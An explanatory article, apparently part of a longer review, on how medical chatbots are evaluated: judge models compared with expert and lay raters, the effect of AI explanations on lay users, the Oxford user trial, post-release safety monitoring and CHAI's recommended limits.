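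Replacing the simulated patient can also change a chatbot's score. Weilnhammer and colleagues first used Claude models as both simulated user and judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score of the nine chatbots, 1.02 on a scale where 1 means no concerning behavior. When GPT-5 took both roles, Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9, which was still better than any other chatbot's score in the first test. Because both roles changed at once, the result doesn't show whether GPT-5 was a more difficult patient or a stricter judge. Having each judge grade both sets of conversations would separate the two effects.

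## Lay raters, patients and real use

Patients can say whether a chatbot's answer was clear, dealt with their question and told them what to do next, but usually not whether it was right. *AfriMed-QA* (Asiedu, 2025) describes a Google test of African health questions that divided the rating this way. Clinicians rated whether answers were correct, omitted or invented anything, or could do harm. People without medical training rated whether answers to consumers' questions were relevant and helpful. Both groups rated how well the answers fitted local conditions, which a patient may know as much about as a doctor. To protect the consumers' privacy, the researchers had them write questions about an assigned disease scenario rather than their own health.

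### Do judge models side with lay people?

An early study suggested that judge models have more in common with lay raters than with experts. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4 choose the better of two answers to each. Ten dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and ten lay people per field chose between the same pairs of answers.

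| Agreement on the better answer | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and lay raters | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |

Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four percentage points and lowered its agreement with the lay raters by the same amount.

In their explanations, the experts pointed out problems that GPT-4 had often missed. One psychologist, for example, called an answer harmful because it told the user what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 also tended to treat the more detailed answer as the clearer one, whereas the experts wanted simple language that wouldn't overwhelm a client.

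Szymanski and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 agreed with lay people because developers train models largely on lay people's preferences. Alternatively, GPT-4 and the lay raters may both have missed the errors and chosen by more visible features, such as the amount of detail. The study can't distinguish these explanations because the lay raters reported only which answer was better overall.

The difference is also less certain than the reported p-value (p < 0.0001) implies. GPT-4's agreement rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that each is a count out of 25 questions. If so, GPT-4 agreed with the lay raters on 20 questions in each field, and with the experts on 16 about diet and 15 about mental health. A gap of four or five questions in either field could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 is also now several generations old.

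A later study can't settle the matter because all its raters had clinical or public health training. *LLMs as Medical Safety Judges* (Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues, 2025), also the source of the experiment with Kyasanur Forest disease, compared five judge models with human raters on eight criteria. The models matched the raters 98% of the time on scientific consensus but only 49% of the time on empathy. A judge that disagreed with these raters about empathy might still have agreed with patients.

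### When a fluent explanation is wrong

Agreement with lay people would be more reassuring if they could tell when an AI system was wrong. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this with 623 people who had no medical background. Each participant classified 12 skin photographs as melanoma or a harmless mole, with and without an AI system's verdict. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two. They also varied what participants saw alongside the verdict.

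| Shown with the AI's verdict | Change in accuracy when the AI was right (points) | Change when the AI was wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Only its confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| The parts of the image that influenced it | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| An explanation written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Of all the formats, written explanations raised accuracy the most when the AI was right and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong. Overall, they raised accuracy by 7.7 points, more than any other format, because the AI was right five times out of six. If the two effects stayed the same size, written explanations would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right less than about 61% of the time.

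GPT-4V wrote explanations for diagnoses made by a separate image classifier, including the wrong ones. It rarely invented signs of disease, but it often pointed to features that were only partly present or hard to see. When the diagnosis was right, participants trusted even poor explanations.

In a second experiment, wrong AI verdicts barely affected 153 primary care physicians. This is weaker evidence of resilience than it seems, because the physicians had little accuracy to lose. Their task, naming a skin disease from a photograph, was much harder, and without AI their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. The 320 medical students who did the same task are a better comparison, and they relied on the AI more than the physicians did. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, quotes Xu as saying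 that experts can check an explanation against what they know, while for other people it may become part of the evidence.

Physicians were less resistant to the AI when they saw its verdict before forming their own. With written explanations, the share who got cases right only when the AI did was 19 percentage points higher if they saw its verdict first. Studies in which clinicians grade answers with a judge model's help therefore call for caution, including the project that cut a reviewer's time from six hours to 35 minutes. If clinicians see the judge's verdict first, their ratings are not an independent test of it.

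### What users value

Lay ratings are still the best guide to what users want. In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* (2026), Huang, Cecil and colleagues collected 1,146 ratings of GPT-4o's answers about children's infections from 191 American parents and other caregivers. They used GPT-4o to write four versions of each answer, in brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic styles. They left out criteria that need medical expertise, such as possible harm and agreement with guidelines, so "accuracy" in this study means how correct an answer seemed to the caregivers.

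Over 80% of the caregivers rated accuracy and credibility as highly important before they saw any answers. In their later ratings, though, each extra point for usefulness multiplied the odds of higher overall satisfaction by 2.53, compared with 2.15 for thoroughness, 1.81 for accuracy and 1.52 for credibility. Comprehensiveness, the number of different aspects an answer covered, made no clear difference (1.05). The order of the top few is uncertain because their confidence intervals overlap. Each person also gave all the ratings at once, so a good overall impression could have raised them all.

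Many caregivers complained that answers were too long. Some liked empathetic language and others found it fake or patronizing. Disclaimers increased trust when the situation was risky but reduced it when the problem was minor. A fixed criterion that rewards every answer for empathy or a disclaimer would miss these differences.

Users' lack of interest in comprehensiveness is a problem for checklists, since completeness is the largest category in HealthBench. A developer could cut some of the extra material without upsetting users, but can't tell from users' ratings which material is safe to cut. Someone who doesn't know why a warning about bleeding is there may see it as one more unwanted paragraph.

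### The German rheumatology chatbots

*Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* describes a German study of ten chatbots in everyday use, which also collected patients' opinions. Researchers built each chatbot on GPT-4o and limited it to the German guideline for one rheumatic disease. The chatbots gave 6,291 answers between September 2025 and January 2026. The automated evaluator, the language model gpt-oss-120b, graded all of them on three-point scales, and two rheumatologists independently graded a random 100.

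| Criterion | Answers given the top rating by the judge | Judge's agreement with each rheumatologist (Gwet's AC2) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 95.3% | 0.91 and 0.96 |
| Correctness | 79.1% | 0.82 and 0.74 |
| Patient-centeredness | 70.4% | 0.87 and 0.82 |
| Completeness | 63.7% | 0.81 and 0.68 |
| Adherence to the guideline | 45.0% | 0.38 (one rheumatologist only) |
| Readiness for patients | 21.9% | 0.48 and 0.50 |

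The judge's agreement with the rheumatologists was lowest on question difficulty (0.15 and 0.19). The agreement figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers appear to have used the same 100 answers to refine the judge's instructions and to test it.

The judge gave only 21.9% of answers the top rating for readiness, while 84.1% of the 602 users who filled in a questionnaire agreed that the answers were easy to understand. These figures are not directly comparable because the users volunteered an overall impression of the chatbot instead of rating each answer. An answer can also be easy to understand but unfit to give to a patient because it is wrong or incomplete.

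The judge's figure is probably much too low, because the rheumatologists gave the top rating for readiness to 93% and 86% of the answers they graded. Most of the gap between the judge and the users therefore seems to come from overly strict grading by the judge, not from patients missing bad answers.

The safety results are harder to interpret. Nearly all answers were rated safe, so the high AC2 is little evidence that the judge can find the rare unsafe one. The judge called 11 answers unsafe, but both rheumatologists confirmed only one, which said that patients could inject cortisone under the skin during a flare. Yet the judge also rated 6.0% of all answers, or about 380, as incorrect, which its instructions defined as a major error with potential for harm. Only 4.7% of answers got less than the top safety rating, so the judge must have rated at least 75 answers both incorrect and completely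 safe. The researchers say that their random sample provides little evidence about how well the judge detects rare dangerous errors.

Users gave a thumbs-up to 92.9% of the answers they rated. Unlike the American caregivers, they mainly complained of too little detail, in 125 of 190 negative ratings. People who have lived with a disease for years may want more depth than a parent with a feverish child.

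Some patients may also know more than the chatbot. One answer, based on an outdated guideline, stated that no JAK inhibitors, a class of drugs, were approved for ankylosing spondylitis, a form of arthritis that affects the spine. Elsewhere in the study, a user commented that two of these drugs, Rinvoq and Xeljanz, are approved for it. Lay people are generally poor judges of accuracy, but a patient's correction is still worth checking.

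### The Oxford trial

People can like an answer and still make the wrong decision. In a randomized trial, Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave doctor-written medical scenarios to about 1,300 members of the British public. Participants had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance or treat themselves at home. Some used one of three chatbots, while a control group used their usual methods, mostly web searches.

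When researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the chatbots, the chatbots identified a correct condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same chatbots did so less than 34.5% of the time, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that these users chose the right course of action in less than 44% of cases, no better than the control group. They seem to have been worse than the control group at naming the condition, according to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026).

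About half of the mistakes seemed to arise because users left out important information, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion, although the scenario described gallstones. Small differences in wording also changed the chatbot's advice. Two people described a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. The chatbot told that person to go to the emergency room and told the other to rest in a dark room.

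Other mistakes occurred after the chatbot had answered. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) explains that chatbots often mixed good and bad recommendations, and users struggled to tell them apart. The researchers also found that chatbots that did well on standard tests without real users did badly with people. A simulated patient could reveal this problem only if it left out the same details as real users and was confused by the same advice, which is hard to achieve.

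An automated evaluator could miss both kinds of mistake. If it were given only the conversation about stomach pains, it might rate indigestion as a reasonable suggestion. A criterion that rewards follow-up questions would help, but the evaluator would still have no record of what the user decided to do. A checklist could give full marks for a correct recommendation even if the user ignored it and chose a worse one from the same answer.

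The trial also has limits. Participants were not ill, and people may describe their own pain better than a scenario they have just read. The chatbots tested are also out of date. OpenAI told the newspaper that newer ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. That should narrow the gap, but only a new trial could measure the change.

### Monitoring after release

Real users ask questions that developers never thought to test, so evaluation has to continue after release. The strictest approach is for clinicians to check everything. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) cites Alan Health's chatbot Mo, where a physician has to rate every reply within 15 minutes. Larger services can instead use automated evaluators to select conversations for clinicians to read.

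*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) describes an oversight system for 350,000 conversations between therapy patients and an AI coach. One evaluator checks each conversation for safety concerns as they arise. Automated quality scores then help select conversations for psychologists and social workers to review. Safety events take priority, and low-scoring or unusually long conversations are more likely to be chosen. The clinicians also read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

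The random sample allows an estimate of recall, though often only a rough one. Suppose an evaluator flags 2,000 of 100,000 conversations, and clinicians confirm that 600 of those are unsafe. If they also find two unsafe conversations among 500 randomly sampled from the unflagged ones, the evaluator probably missed about 390. Its recall would then be about 60%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 30% to 93%.

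Monitoring can be useful even without a reliable estimate of a chatbot's overall safety rate. *MATRI* (2026) describes a maternal health assistant whose team reviews conversations every week for missed emergencies, needless referrals and technical faults such as calculation errors. The team uses the results to find and fix recurring problems. It doesn't treat its risk labels as confirmed by clinicians, so it doesn't use them to calculate an overall safety rate.

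The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which publishes guidance on AI in health care, does recommend numerical limits. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* includes these measures for chatbots that give general health advice:

| Measure | Recommended level | When |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with reference answers | At least 85% | Before and after release |
| Conversations flagged as unsafe | Below 0.01% | Before and after release |
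| Average user satisfaction | At least 4.2 out of 5 | After release |
| Users who report a distressing or harmful experience | Below 1% | After release |

The limit for unsafe conversations is one in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that a chatbot meets it, clinicians would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen conversations and find none unsafe. Developers will instead rely on automated flags, which CHAI allows. But the framework sets no minimum recall for the system that flags conversations, so any chatbot could pass if its evaluator flagged nothing. An evaluator that wrongly flagged 1% of safe conversations would also give a misleading result, because it would put a chatbot that had no unsafe conversations at 100 times the limit.

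The limit is also far below the rates researchers have found. A study cited in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* found that 5% to 13% of answers from four public chatbots were unsafe, depending on the chatbot, though the study's questions may have been harder than typical ones.

Reports from users are a separate check that can reveal distress an evaluator would not notice in the text. But they miss harms that users don't connect with the chatbot. If a woman on warfarin had a bleed a week after taking ibuprofen, she might never think to report her conversation with the chatbot.

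### Do higher scores lead to better health?

There is little evidence that answers with higher evaluator scores lead to better decisions or better health. The German researchers did not measure patients' outcomes, and neither did the developers of a chatbot for clinicians who treat long COVID. In *Grounded in Consensus, In Step With Emerging Science* (2026), the developers say their judge model's scores also didn't show how clinicians behaved. They are now having six experts write reference answers and review the chatbot's output, which will help calibrate the evaluator but won't show whether patients benefit.

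Research on chatbots more generally has a similar gap. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that experiments on whether people follow chatbots' advice or seek care relied mostly on what people said they would do. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that no benchmark, however well designed, can establish that its scores reflect real outcomes.

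The Oxford trial comes closer because it measured decisions. Researchers could have an evaluator grade the conversations from such a trial and check whether people made better decisions after higher-scoring ones. A link would be encouraging but not conclusive, because someone who describes their symptoms well will probably get a better answer and would probably make a better decision even without that answer.

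A stronger test would randomly assign people to two versions of a chatbot, one of which scores clearly higher with the evaluator. If 44% of people made the right decision with the lower-scoring version, researchers would need about 1,100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. The trial would be about twice the size of Oxford's, and much easier to run than one that measures whether patients recover or get worse.
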